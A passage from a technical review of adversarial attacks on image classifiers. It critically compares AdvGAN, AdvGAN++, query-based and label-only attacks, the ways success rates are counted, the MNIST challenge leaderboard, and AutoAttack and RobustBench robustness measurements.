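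### Query-based attacks in 2025 and 2026

Many newer attacks don't use a shared copy of the classifier and instead search for a perturbation separately for each image. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach, 2026) compared three of them on the same CIFAR-10 classifier, with the usual perturbation budget of 8 out of 255 and access to class scores. All three attacks were untargeted and succeeded on at least 99.8% of images. SimBA, which tries random directions one at a time, averaged 233 queries per image. Square Attack, which adds random coloured squares, averaged 147, and the paper's own method, RIBA, averaged 107.

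RIBA works rather like dynamic distillation on a single image. After each query, the attack updates a very small network that predicts how well any given perturbation would work. It then uses that network's gradients to improve its perturbations without making more queries. The network's predictions only have to be accurate for one image, which may be why the attack needs so few queries.

At RIBA's average, 110,000 queries would be enough to attack about 1,000 images. AdvGAN would have to attack more than that to use fewer queries per image than RIBA in this example. Its 2018 success rates on CIFAR-10 were about 80%. The comparison is rough, because AdvGAN's attack was targeted and the classifiers were different. None of these sources tests AdvGAN alongside the newer attacks.

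*Test-Time Collective Action* (2026) provides some direct evidence that sharing a copy of the classifier saves queries. Users of a CIFAR-100 classifier pooled their queries to train one local model. The group matched separate Square Attacks with far fewer total queries, until it reached a ceiling of about 83% accuracy. The saving may be overstated, because a different loss function could have made the targeted version of Square Attack more efficient.

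Withholding the scores protects a service less than it used to. Liu and colleagues' untargeted label-only attack succeeded on all 200 ImageNet photographs in one test, with a per-pixel limit of 0.05. It needed an average of 180 queries and a median of 39, while its strongest competitor averaged 249. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) still describes label-only attacks as needing thousands of queries, compared with dozens for attacks that use scores.

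Targeted attacks that use only labels still need many more queries, generally 10,000 to 50,000 according to *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025). Starting from a perturbation made on a local surrogate model can reduce this number. It cut one label-only attack's average from 10,522 queries to 2,350, and half of the images needed no more than 12. Mistakes in the surrogate matter less here because the attack then corrects the perturbation using the target classifier's outputs.

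## What do the success rates on MNIST and CIFAR-10 measure?

Xiao and colleagues report success rates for AdvGAN from 5.6% to 99.3%. The rates vary mostly because the classifiers under attack differ. AdvGAN nearly always fools ordinary classifiers but seldom fools ones trained to resist attacks. A success rate also depends on which images the researcher includes and how the researcher defines success, so two papers could report different rates for the same altered images.

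### Counting one attack in several ways

Suppose an attacker has 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, 100 from each class, and a generator that should make the classifier label everything as a cat. The budget is 8 out of 255. Before the attack, the classifier is right about 92% of the images in each class. Of the 900 images that don't show cats, 828 therefore start with the correct label and 72 with a wrong one. The attack then gives these (invented) results:

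| Images that don't show cats | Total | Labelled "cat" | Another wrong label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct before the attack | 828 | 570 | 81 | 177 |
| Wrong before the attack | 72 | 60 | 9 | 3 |
| Together | 900 | 630 | 90 | 180 |

The classifier also labels 98 of the 100 altered cats as cats. All of the following success rates describe this one attack:

| Images counted | Label that counts as a success | Success rate |
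|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | "Cat" | 728 / 1,000 = 72.8% |
| 900 without cats | "Cat" | 630 / 900 = 70.0% |
| 828 without cats, correct before | "Cat" | 570 / 828 = 68.8% |
| 900 without cats | Any wrong label | 720 / 900 = 80.0% |
| 828 without cats, correct before | Any wrong label | 651 / 828 = 78.6% |

When the attack's target class is "cat", counting all 1,000 images includes 98 cats as successes, although the attack didn't need to change them. Counting only the other images still includes photographs that the classifier got wrong without the attack. Accepting any wrong label adds images that the attack pushed into a class other than "cat".

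The choice of images changes the success rate of a strong attack like this one by only a few points, but it can account for nearly all of a weak attack's success rate. If any wrong label counts as a success, a generator that changed nothing would still score 8% on the 900 images, but zero on the 828 that the classifier labels correctly without an attack.

Adversarially trained classifiers tend to make more mistakes on ordinary images, so an attack's success rate against them depends more on whether it is calculated over all images or only those the classifier originally labelled correctly. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network labelled 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. PGD's success rate is therefore 54.2% over all images, but 47.5% over the images the network originally labelled correctly, assuming that PGD never corrects a mistake.

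The budget has a larger effect than either choice. If halving it to 4 out of 255 cut the 570 successes to 410, the rate would fall from 68.8% to 49.5%. Comparing attacks at different budgets is especially risky near the limit a classifier was trained to withstand. Mądry and colleagues trained their MNIST network against changes of up to 0.3, and its accuracy under PGD dropped sharply when the budget slightly exceeded that.

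Rounding can also undo some successes. An image file stores each pixel value as one of 256 levels, but a generator can output values in between, which must be rounded when the image is saved. AdvGAN's margin loss can leave successful images close to the classifier's boundary, so rounding may restore the correct label. If this happened to 20 of the 570 images, the success rate would be 66.4%.

Rounding probably has little effect on CIFAR-10, where the limit is 8 levels and rounding moves a value by at most half a level. It could matter more in the ImageNet test, where the limit of 0.01 is 2.55 levels. Rounding a full-sized change to the nearest level gives 3, which exceeds the limit, while rounding it down to 2 removes 22% of the change. Xiao and colleagues don't say whether they rounded their images before measuring success.

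### Undefended classifiers

With full access to the classifier during training, AdvGAN had these success rates in targeted attacks:

| Classifier | Accuracy on untouched images | AdvGAN success rate |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, model A | 99.0% | 97.9% |
| MNIST, model B | 99.2% | 97.1% |
| MNIST, model C | 99.1% | 98.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | 92.4% | 94.7% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 95.0% | 99.3% |

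Xiao and colleagues don't specify which images they counted, but at rates this high the choice makes little difference. If the 94.7% included images that already belonged to the target class, and all of those succeeded, the rate on the remaining images would be 94.1%.

AdvGAN's strength is harder to judge from these numbers because undefended classifiers are so easy to fool. Mądry and colleagues found that single-step FGSM reduced an undefended MNIST network's accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard for defended classifiers, the accuracy of an undefended CIFAR-10 network included for comparison falls from 94.78% to 0.0% under a standard set of attacks. Any wrong label counts as a success for those attacks, which makes success easier than in AdvGAN's targeted attacks. But Carlini and Wagner's attack, also targeted, had already succeeded on every image in their MNIST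 test.

Xiao and colleagues don't report success rates for FGSM or Carlini and Wagner's attack on these five undefended classifiers, so readers can't use the table to compare AdvGAN with them. The table does show that one pass through a trained generator can fool an undefended classifier on nearly every image.

AdvGAN also succeeded on all 100 photographs in the ImageNet test. A perfect score on a sample this small is still compatible with a true success rate of about 97%.

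### Defended classifiers

Xiao and colleagues then tried AdvGAN's images on classifiers that had gone through adversarial training. They used three versions of this defence:

- FGSM training adds single-step adversarial images, made against the network as it trains.
- Ensemble training also adds FGSM images made against two other architectures, so that the network sees attacks that don't depend on its own weights.
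- Iterative training uses PGD, as in Mądry and colleagues' work.

The success rates were far lower:

| Classifier | Defence | FGSM | Carlini–Wagner | AdvGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, model A | FGSM training | 4.3% | 4.6% | 8.0% |
| | Ensemble | 1.6% | 4.2% | 6.3% |
| | Iterative | 4.4% | 2.96% | 5.6% |
| MNIST, model B | FGSM training | 6.0% | 4.5% | 7.2% |
| | Ensemble | 2.7% | 3.18% | 5.8% |
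| | Iterative | 9.0% | 3.0% | 6.6% |
| MNIST, model C | FGSM training | 2.7% | 2.95% | 18.7% |
| | Ensemble | 1.6% | 2.2% | 13.5% |
| | Iterative | 1.6% | 1.9% | 12.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | FGSM training | 13.10% | 11.9% | 16.03% |
| | Ensemble | 10.00% | 10.3% | 14.32% |
| | Iterative | 22.8% | 21.4% | 29.47% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | FGSM training | 5.04% | 7.61% | 14.26% |
| | Ensemble | 4.65% | 8.43% | 13.94% |
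| | Iterative | 14.9% | 13.90% | 20.75% |

AdvGAN's success rates range from 5.6% to 18.7% on MNIST and from 13.9% to 29.5% on CIFAR-10. It has the highest rate in 14 of the 15 rows. The exception is model B with iterative training, where FGSM reached 9.0% and AdvGAN 6.6%. Xiao and colleagues nevertheless describe AdvGAN's rates as higher than those of both competitors.

The success rates in the table measure how well these attacks transfer to a defended classifier that the attacker had no access to. Xiao and colleagues made the images against the undefended version, then tested them on a separately trained, defended network with the same architecture. They call this a "weaker threat model", in which the attacker doesn't know that a defence exists. An attacker who had the defended classifier's weights could train the generator against it directly, and would probably do much better.

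Mądry and colleagues measured how large this difference can be. Their defended CIFAR-10 network had these accuracies:

| Images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Untouched | 87.3% |
| 7-step PGD against an undefended copy | 86.0% |
| 7-step PGD against another defended copy | 64.2% |
| 7-step PGD against the network itself | 50.0% |
| 20-step PGD against the network itself | 45.8% |

The network classifies only half the images correctly under a direct attack, although it looks almost immune to images made in the same number of steps against an undefended copy.

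The same experiment suggests that many of the CIFAR-10 "successes" in Xiao and colleagues' table may be ordinary mistakes. They based their Wide ResNet on code from Mądry and colleagues, whose own version, after iterative training, mislabelled 12.7% of untouched images and 14.4% of FGSM images made against an undefended copy. For the same kind of test, Xiao and colleagues report an FGSM success rate of 14.9%. The close match suggests that they counted wrong labels across all images, including those the classifier would have got wrong anyway.

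If so, AdvGAN's 20.75% on that network includes perhaps 13 points of ordinary error and 8 points caused by the attack. Ordinary error would also explain why all three attacks on CIFAR-10 seem to do best against iterative training, which should be the strongest of the three defences. Iterative training makes a classifier much less accurate on ordinary images, and these extra errors would raise every attack's score. Xiao and colleagues don't report the defended classifiers' accuracy on untouched images, which would settle the question.

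AdvGAN would still lead if the ordinary errors were subtracted. On the Wide ResNet with iterative training, the success rates would be roughly 8% for AdvGAN, 2% for FGSM and 1% for Carlini and Wagner's attack. On MNIST, the correction would be small because defended networks make few ordinary errors.

Xiao and colleagues suggest that AdvGAN leads because its images are closer to real ones, but the lead may instead come from how they ran Carlini and Wagner's smallest-change attack. They set κ = 0, so the attack's images probably stopped at the undefended network's boundary, and such images tend to transfer poorly. A higher κ would have made the comparison fairer, although Mądry and colleagues' results suggest the gain might be modest. On MNIST, their defended network was 97.0% accurate on images made against an independently trained copy with the ordinary version of Carlini and Wagner's loss,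 and 96.4% accurate with κ = 50.

### Defended classifiers in the black-box test

In the black-box version, Xiao and colleagues trained AdvGAN against a local copy of the target classifier, made by dynamic distillation. The target was model B on MNIST and a ResNet on CIFAR-10. For FGSM and Carlini and Wagner's attack, they used no such copy and instead generated the images using model A on MNIST and the Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10.

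| Images | Defence | FGSM | Carlini–Wagner | AdvGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | FGSM training | 3.1% | 3.5% | 11.5% |
| | Ensemble | 2.5% | 3.4% | 10.3% |
| | Iterative | 2.4% | 2.5% | 12.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM training | 13.58% | 10.8% | 15.96% |
| | Ensemble | 10.49% | 9.6% | 12.47% |
| | Iterative | 22.96% | 21.70% | 24.28% |

AdvGAN has the highest success rate in every row, but it had more information because its local copy was trained on the black-box classifier's responses to queries. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the benefit of the generator from the benefit of the queries. Running FGSM on the same distilled copy would have separated the two.

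On MNIST, AdvGAN did better here than it had with full access to the undefended model B. Against iterative training, for instance, its success rate was 12.2% instead of 6.6%. This may be because the local copy had the architecture of model C, which may lead the generator to perturbations that transfer better. AdvGAN's images for model C were also the most successful in the semi-white-box test. Whatever the reason, the result shows that these numbers depend much more on which network supplied the gradients than on the attacker's access to the undefended classifier.

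### The MNIST challenge

The *MNIST challenge* (2017) was a public contest in which Mądry's group invited attacks on one of its defended networks. The group published the architecture and training code but kept the weights secret. Participants submitted altered versions of all 10,000 MNIST test images, with no pixel changed by more than 0.3, and the organisers measured the network's accuracy on them.

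AdvGAN came first with 92.76%, which is the classifier's accuracy under attack, so a lower number is better for the attacker. Xiao and colleagues write that AdvGAN achieved "92.76% accuracy", which is easy to misread as a success rate. The network mislabelled 7.24% of the images, or 724 of them. Mądry and colleagues' paper gives 98.8% as their defended network's accuracy on untouched digits. If the secret network is equally accurate, it would have mislabelled about 120 images without any attack.

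The runner-up was a PGD attack by Florian Tramèr, which used three adversarially trained copies of the network as surrogates and left the secret network 93.54% accurate. AdvGAN fooled the secret network on 78 more images. Choosing a good surrogate helped Tramèr's attack, since PGD against an undefended network left the secret network 96.81% accurate.

Xiao and colleagues also attacked the challenge's public network, a defended classifier whose weights were available, so the generator could train directly against it. This makes the result better evidence of AdvGAN's strength than the transfer tests. AdvGAN lowered the network's accuracy to 88.93%, compared with 91.69% for Carlini and Wagner's attack, 93.66% for PGD and 95.23% for FGSM.

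The PGD figure probably understates what PGD can do. Mądry and colleagues' defended MNIST network was 93.2% accurate under 40 steps from one starting point, close to Xiao and colleagues' 93.66%. Its accuracy fell to 89.3% with 100 steps and 20 random restarts, which let the attacker run PGD on each image several times and need only one run to succeed. AdvGAN's lead over PGD would likely have been much smaller against this more thorough attack, although the generator needs only one attempt per image.

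No one overtook AdvGAN on the black-box leaderboard, because the organisers stopped accepting entries in October 2017, three weeks after AdvGAN's submission. They then released the secret weights and opened a separate leaderboard for white-box attacks. AdvGAN is not on that leaderboard, and its 88.93% comes from a different network, so it can only be compared approximately with the entries there. Twelve of them reduced accuracy below 88.93%. Samarth Gupta submitted the first of these in May 2018, an attack on the difference between logits that left the network 88.85% accurate. The strongest, Siyuan Yi's Guided Local Attack from August 2021, reduced accuracy to 88.00%.

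In those three years, the record improved by only 85 images out of 10,000. The later attacks use very different methods. Square Attack, for example, uses no gradients and reached 88.25%. The similar results from so many approaches suggest, but don't prove, that few further weaknesses remain within the budget.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Researchers in this field have repeatedly tested their own defences with attacks that are too weak and concluded that the defences work. AutoAttack reduces this risk by running four attacks with settings fixed in advance. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) calls it the standard benchmark for adversarial robustness, and *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) says it is widely regarded as the most reliable one.

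Two of the four attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One maximises cross-entropy. The other uses a loss called the difference of logits ratio, which in its untargeted form is

DLR = −(z_y − max over i ≠ y of zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z_y is the logit of the true class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits. If an image of a 3 has logits of 5.0 for "3", 4.1 for "8" and 2.0 for "7", and lower logits for the other digits, the loss is −0.9 / 3.0 = −0.3. Multiplying every logit by 10 doesn't change this loss, but cross-entropy, computed over only these three classes, would fall from 0.38 to about 0.0001, and its gradient would nearly vanish. So a classifier could seem robust to a cross-entropy attack just because its logits are large.

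The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and succeeds if that perturbation is within the budget. The fourth, Square Attack, can still work when a defence makes the gradients useless.

Robust accuracy is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly both before the attack and under all four attacks. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 930 of 1,000 untouched images. If the first attack fools it on 180 of those, the second on 20 of the remaining 750, the third on none and the fourth on 5 more, the robust accuracy is 725 / 1,000 = 72.5%. Robust accuracy results are easier to compare than the 2018 success rates because they use a fixed denominator and definition of success.

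Researchers still test less thoroughly to save computation. For example, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) tests on a quarter of the CIFAR images and leaves out the FAB attack because it is much less effective. The resulting accuracies are about half a percentage point higher than those on the public leaderboard.

That leaderboard is RobustBench, which publishes AutoAttack results for defended classifiers. At the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8 out of 255, the best robust accuracy is 73.71%. The classifier comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) and was trained with an additional 300 million synthetic images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* still listed it first in June 2026. The classifier correctly labels 93.68% of unmodified images, so the attacks fool it on about 21% of the images it would otherwise label correctly. Mądry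 and colleagues' CIFAR-10 defence, which was the state of the art when AdvGAN appeared, has a robust accuracy of 44.04%.

AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness, because its attacks aren't tailored to a particular defence. In an adaptive attack, the attacker studies the defence and changes the attack to get around it. One classifier on RobustBench uses an extra operation, MeanSparse, that suppresses small variations in the network's internal features. Its robust accuracy under AutoAttack is 75.28%, which would put it first. But MeanSparse also blocks much of the gradient that an attacker needs. When an adaptive attack replaced MeanSparse with a smoother approximation in the gradient calculation, accuracy fell to 73.10%, and RobustBench ranks the classifier second.

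A stronger attack can greatly reduce a defence's measured accuracy. The accuracy of k-Winners-Take-All, a 2020 defence, fell from 18.50% to 7.40% when attackers used many more random restarts of Square Attack. RobustBench therefore ranks classifiers by the lowest accuracy that any known attack has achieved, rather than by AutoAttack alone.

### What a generator's score can prove

An adversarial image that fools the classifier proves a weakness at that image, but a failed attempt doesn't rule one out, because a different perturbation within the same budget might have worked. An attack can therefore only give an upper limit on a classifier's robust accuracy. AdvGAN's result on the public MNIST network shows that the network's robust accuracy is at most 88.93%, though the true figure could be much lower.

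A lower limit on robust accuracy requires a different method. Some researchers use a verifier, a program that tries to prove mathematically that no perturbation within the budget can change the label. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) defines certified accuracy as the share of images for which the verifier finds such a proof. The true robust accuracy is between this figure and the accuracy under the best attack. For one small CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench, the two limits are 32.24% and 32.64%, so the true value is known to within 0.4 percentage points. The tradeoff is that the network correctly classifies only 44.73% of unmodified images.

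A generator is less suited than AutoAttack to finding a tight upper limit on robust accuracy, since it produces only one perturbation per image, with no further attempts if that one fails. It could still be useful alongside other attacks. If a generator trained against the defended classifier fooled it on even a few images where AutoAttack had failed, that limit would fall. AdvGAN's 2018 results don't show whether this would happen with today's classifiers, which are much more robust than the ones it was tested on.

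A success within the budget may not be a genuine adversarial example, because a person must still be able to recognise the original content. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* found that people also misread many of the altered images that the leading CIFAR-10 network got wrong. Under the usual rules, an attack that makes a frog unrecognisable to everyone still counts as a success, so even a perfect classifier could not reach 100% accuracy.

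## Are a classifier's internal features a better input than the image?

AdvGAN's generator receives only an image's pixels, so it has to learn which of them affect the classifier. The classifier's layers already contain that kind of information. *AdvGAN++* (Mangla, Jandial and colleagues, 2019) therefore feeds the generator the classifier's internal features instead of the image. The paper reports higher success rates than AdvGAN's on every classifier tested, but its comparison has several faults and doesn't isolate the effect of the features.

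### A decoder that draws the whole image

Each convolutional layer of a classifier outputs a stack of grids, called channels. A channel records how strongly one learned pattern appears at each position in the image. AdvGAN++ runs the original image x through the target classifier and takes the output of the last convolutional layer, f(x). It joins these features to a list of random numbers, z, and feeds both to the generator:

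x′ = G(z | f(x))

The output x′ is the complete adversarial image, whereas AdvGAN's generator outputs only a perturbation.

AdvGAN's generator first shrinks the image and then enlarges the result. In AdvGAN++ the classifier does the shrinking, so the generator needs only the second half, a decoder. Mangla and colleagues say that this reduces the computation needed for training and for producing images, but they give no timings. The image still has to pass through nearly the whole classifier before the decoder can start, which in a ResNet-32 means 31 of the 32 layers with weights. An attacker could compute the features of each training image once and store them, but every new image needs its own pass through the classifier.

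Using features as input also weakens the semi-white-box property. A trained AdvGAN generator works without the classifier, whereas AdvGAN++ needs the classifier's convolutional layers for every new image. An attacker who had the weights during training can keep a copy and still carry out the attack, but must then run two networks.

The random numbers could let the generator produce several versions of one adversarial image, so an attacker could try another if the first failed. But none of the losses rewards variety, so the generator may learn to ignore the random numbers. Mangla and colleagues don't report whether changing them changes the image.

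### Three losses and a training loop

The combined loss has the same three parts as AdvGAN's, though the details differ:

L = L_GAN + α · L_adv + β · L_pert

L_GAN = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(x′))]

L_adv = E[M_y(x′)]

L_pert = E[‖x − x′‖₂]

M is the target classifier and M_y(x′) is the probability it gives to the true label y. (Mangla and colleagues write t for the true label, while in AdvGAN's formulas t is the target label.) Each training iteration has three steps:

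1. Take a batch of images, draw random numbers for each and compute the images' features.
2. Update the discriminator to raise L_GAN, so that it separates real images from generated ones better.
3. Draw new random numbers for the same images and update the generator to lower the combined loss.

Mangla and colleagues use the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.01, ten times AdvGAN's. They also use label smoothing, which replaces the discriminator's target scores of 0 and 1 with less extreme values to keep training stable.

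The attack loss is untargeted, since a shift toward any label other than y lowers it. Suppose again that the classifier gives an altered 3 logits of 5.0 for "3", 4.1 for "8" and 2.0 for "7", and ignore the other digits. The probability of "3", and therefore the loss, is 0.69. If the logit for "3" falls to 4.0, the classifier switches to "8", but the probability of "3" is still 0.45 and the generator continues to push it down. AdvGAN's margin loss would already be zero at that point. AdvGAN++ images may therefore end up further past the classifier's boundary, which should help them fool other classifiers too, but that advantage would come from the loss rather than the features.

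The size loss is the L2 distance between the two images, without AdvGAN's threshold. How much it limits the attack depends on the weights α and β, but Mangla and colleagues give no values for them, and their written-out algorithm omits both. If both were 1, fooling the classifier completely would lower the attack loss by at most 1. Ignoring the realism loss, an attack would then reduce the total loss only if it added less than 1 to the L2 distance. For comparison, a CIFAR-10 perturbation that uses the full budget of 8 out of 255 on every value has an L2 norm of 1.74. Anyone rebuilding AdvGAN++ would have to find suitable weights by trial and error.

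The discriminator's real images come from the whole training set, whereas AdvGAN requires them to come from the original class. Only the size loss therefore penalizes the decoder for redrawing a 3 as a convincing 8.

### What the decoder has to rebuild

If AdvGAN's generator outputs zeros, the result is the original image. An untrained decoder outputs an image that doesn't resemble the original, which makes an untargeted attack almost trivial. If the decoder produced the same meaningless picture for every input, the classifier would give every picture the same label, and with ten equally common classes that label would be wrong 90% of the time. Rebuilding the original picture without also restoring its label is the hard part, so AdvGAN++'s success rates mean little without a limit on how far its images may differ from the originals.

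The size and spatial resolution of the decoder's input depend on which layer the features come from. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015) introduced the standard ResNet-32 for CIFAR-10, whose last convolutional layer outputs 64 channels of 8 by 8, or 4,096 numbers. That is more than the 3,072 values in the image, but the grid is coarser, with one position for every block of 4 by 4 pixels. The network then averages each channel, which leaves 64 numbers. If the decoder received those averages, it would have to rebuild 48 pixel values from each one.

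Mangla and colleagues specify only the "last convolutional layer". This seems more likely to mean the 4,096 numbers, because averaging is a separate step after that layer. Their MNIST classifier is architecture C from *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), whose last convolutional layer also has 64 channels. If its convolutions don't pad the edges of the image, each channel is 11 by 11, so the layer outputs 7,744 numbers, compared with 784 pixels in the image.

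Even if the features contain more numbers than the image has pixels, the decoder may not be able to recover the image. Classifiers learn features that separate the classes, so changing the background shade in a photograph of a frog can have little effect on them. Suppose two photographs have identical features but differ by 0.2 in one pixel value. With the same random numbers, the decoder outputs the same image for both, so it must be wrong by at least 0.1 for one of them, more than three times the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 0.031. Different random numbers wouldn't fix this, because they contain no information about the photograph.

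Fine detail is a problem even for generators that receive the pixels. Baluja and Fischer's whole-image networks, for example, smoothed it away on ImageNet.

An attacker could enforce a limit by clipping the decoder's output to within ε of the original image. But this uses the original pixels, and in effect turns the output back into a perturbation, part of which is reconstruction error. Mangla and colleagues don't describe any clipping.

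### The results on undefended classifiers

These are the success rates that Mangla and colleagues report for classifiers without a defence:

| Classifier | AdvGAN++ | AdvGAN, as copied in 2019 | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet C | 98.4% | 97.9% | 0.5 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | 97.2% | 94.7% | 2.5 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 99.92% | 99.3% | 0.62 |

The AdvGAN column repeats figures from the 2018 paper, but the MNIST figure comes from the wrong row. In Xiao and colleagues' table, 97.9% is the rate for model A, and the rate for model C is 98.3%. With the correct figure, AdvGAN++'s lead on MNIST shrinks from 0.5 points to 0.1, or about 10 of the 10,000 test images.

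Even that comparison involves two different networks, both called C. Xiao and colleagues' C is Carlini and Wagner's network, whereas Mangla and colleagues took theirs from *Ensemble Adversarial Training*.

A larger problem is that AdvGAN's figures are for targeted attacks and AdvGAN++'s are for untargeted ones, which are easier. On ResNet-32, AdvGAN failed to produce the target label for 5.3% of images. If the classifier gave slightly under half of those images another wrong label, AdvGAN would match AdvGAN++'s 97.2% without retraining, once any wrong label counted as a success. On the corrected MNIST figures, only 6% of AdvGAN's failures would need another wrong label for it to match AdvGAN++. The Wide ResNet result is harder to explain this way, since about 89% of the failures would need one. An AdvGAN generator trained for an untargeted attack would probably do better than these estimates.

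The budgets may differ as well. Mangla and colleagues require the distance between the original and adversarial images to be below some ε but never give its value. Their definition also covers only norms with a finite p, which leaves out the L-infinity norm that Xiao and colleagues used. They don't report the average distance either. A slightly larger budget could easily produce gains of 0.1 to 2.5 points.

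### The results on defended classifiers

Mangla and colleagues also tested their images on classifiers that had gone through adversarial training. As in the AdvGAN tests, they made the images against the undefended version of each network. The leads here are much larger, but the AdvGAN column has another copying error:

| Classifier | Defence | AdvGAN, as copied in 2019 | AdvGAN, as published in 2018 | AdvGAN++ |
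|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, C | FGSM training | 18.7% | 18.7% | 20.02% |
| | Iterative | 13.5% | 12.6% | 27.31% |
| | Ensemble | 12.6% | 13.5% | 28.01% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | FGSM training | 16.03% | 16.03% | 29.36% |
| | Iterative | 14.32% | 29.47% | 32.34% |
| | Ensemble | 29.47% | 14.32% | 34.74% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | FGSM training | 14.26% | 14.26% | 26.12% |
| | Iterative | 13.94% | 20.75% | 43.2% |
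| | Ensemble | 20.75% | 13.94% | 23.54% |

The 2018 table lists ensemble training before iterative training, and the 2019 table reverses the labels without moving the numbers. The version Mangla and colleagues published at a workshop has the same error. Correcting it cuts AdvGAN++'s lead on the iteratively trained ResNet-32 from 18.0 points to 2.9 and raises its lead on the ensemble-trained one from 5.3 points to 20.4. AdvGAN++ is ahead in every row under either labelling.

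Most of these leads seem too large to come from the choice of target alone, but they don't show that the features are responsible. The attack loss may push AdvGAN++'s images further past the decision boundary, and the unknown budget also matters.

The 43.2% on the iteratively trained Wide ResNet is especially hard to interpret. Mądry and colleagues' defended CIFAR-10 network mislabelled 14.0% of PGD images made against an undefended copy and 50.0% of those made against the network itself. AdvGAN++ comes close to 50.0% without using the defended network. It may have changed its images more than the usual budget allows, or the defence may have been weaker. Mangla and colleagues cite an earlier iterative version of FGSM for this defence, whereas Xiao and colleagues used the PGD training from Mądry's group.

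On MNIST, *Ensemble Adversarial Training* provides a better comparison than the AdvGAN column because it uses the same architecture, C, with a known budget of 0.3. FGSM images made against the undefended network fooled the FGSM-trained version 11.9% of the time, so AdvGAN++'s 20.02% is an improvement if its budget was no larger. But FGSM images made against another architecture, B, fooled the same FGSM-trained network 29.3% of the time, so a single gradient step on a well-chosen surrogate did better than the trained generator.

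AdvGAN++ compares more favourably on ensemble-trained networks. The strongest of 12 attacks in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* fooled the more vulnerable of two ensemble-trained versions of C on 17.2% of images. AdvGAN++ reached 28.01%, though again with an unknown budget.

The mix-up between the two networks called C could also matter a lot here. Xiao and colleagues report that FGSM succeeded 2.7% of the time against the FGSM-trained version of their model C, compared with 11.9% for the other C in the same kind of test. That gap of about 9 points is far larger than AdvGAN++'s 1.3-point lead in the same row, although the two studies may also have counted successes differently.

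### Transfer to other architectures

Mangla and colleagues then tried the images on undefended classifiers with a different architecture:

| Images made against | Tested on | AdvGAN++ success rate |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet C | LeNet B | 20.24% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | Wide ResNet | 48.22% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | ResNet-32 | 89.4% |

*AdvGAN++* calls its images "significantly transferable", which is fair for the last row but not for MNIST. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, FGSM images made against architecture C fooled architecture B 59.9% of the time, almost three times as often as the AdvGAN++ images succeeded. AdvGAN++ would compare better if its perturbations were much smaller than 0.3, but readers can't check that from the published results.

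The table has no matching AdvGAN column because Xiao and colleagues didn't test AdvGAN's transfer between undefended classifiers in this way. Their black-box results involve querying the target, so they aren't comparable.

### Could the features help at all?

AdvGAN++ differs from AdvGAN in its input, output, attack loss, random numbers and learning rate, so comparing the two doesn't show whether features are a better input. A fair test would train two generators with the same budget and the same kind of target, one receiving pixels and the other features. Mangla and colleagues don't report such a test. In the closest experiment, Baluja and Fischer added a late layer's activations to the image, which raised some success rates and lowered others, all by less than three points. Their generator still received the image, so the experiment didn't test features alone.

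Using internal features as input could plausibly help, because a ResNet's logits are weighted sums of its averaged features. A decoder given the features could easily compute which wrong class is closest and target it. A generator given pixels has to learn a much more complicated calculation to identify that class.

A classifier's internal features can't give the generator any new information about the image, because the classifier computes them from the pixels. They can also leave information out, so a decoder can't always recover the pixels from them. A large enough generator could learn to compute the same features itself, so any advantage must come from making the attack easier to learn.

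### Are internal features especially fragile?

Mangla and colleagues justify their design differently, using a finding from *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models* (Kumari, Singh and colleagues, 2019) that small changes to a network's internal features can easily change its answer.

Kumari and colleagues split a classifier at layer i into h_i, which turns the image into features, and g_i, which turns the features into a label. They used PGD to perturb the features directly and measured how often g_i still gave the right label. They set each layer's perturbation budget by measuring how much ordinary adversarial images changed that layer's features. In adversarially trained classifiers, g_i was less robust than the classifier as a whole.

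This fragility seems to matter for defence. Kumari and colleagues fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 classifier for two passes through the training data, on perturbed features as well as perturbed images. Its accuracy under 10-step PGD was 53.84%, compared with 47.12% after the same amount of ordinary adversarial training.

But fragile features aren't necessarily a good input for a generator. AdvGAN++ receives the original image's features but outputs pixels, from which the classifier computes new features. To exploit a fragile layer, the generator must find a small pixel change that produces the harmful feature change, and there may not be one. For example, if the label flips when one feature rises from 0.4 to 0.5, but no allowed pixel change can raise that feature by more than 0.06, the attacker can't exploit the layer's fragility.

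Kumari and colleagues' results suggest that no permitted image would produce many of the harmful feature changes. Their feature budget limits the size of the changes but not how they are combined. If permitted images could produce all the harmful changes, the whole classifier would be as easy to fool as g_i. It seemed more robust, so many of those changes were probably out of reach, unless PGD on the pixels failed to find the right images.

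The finding fits AdvGAN++ poorly in two other ways. It concerns adversarially trained classifiers, while Mangla and colleagues trained their generators against undefended ones, which are already easy to fool through the pixels. Kumari and colleagues also found that robustness generally fell with depth but rose again in the last few layers, including the last convolutional layer, from which AdvGAN++ takes its features.

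Kumari and colleagues did build an attack that exploits fragile features directly. It first finds a feature change that fools g_i, then searches for a pixel change that reproduces it, and repeats both steps. The results were close to those of PGD on the pixels:

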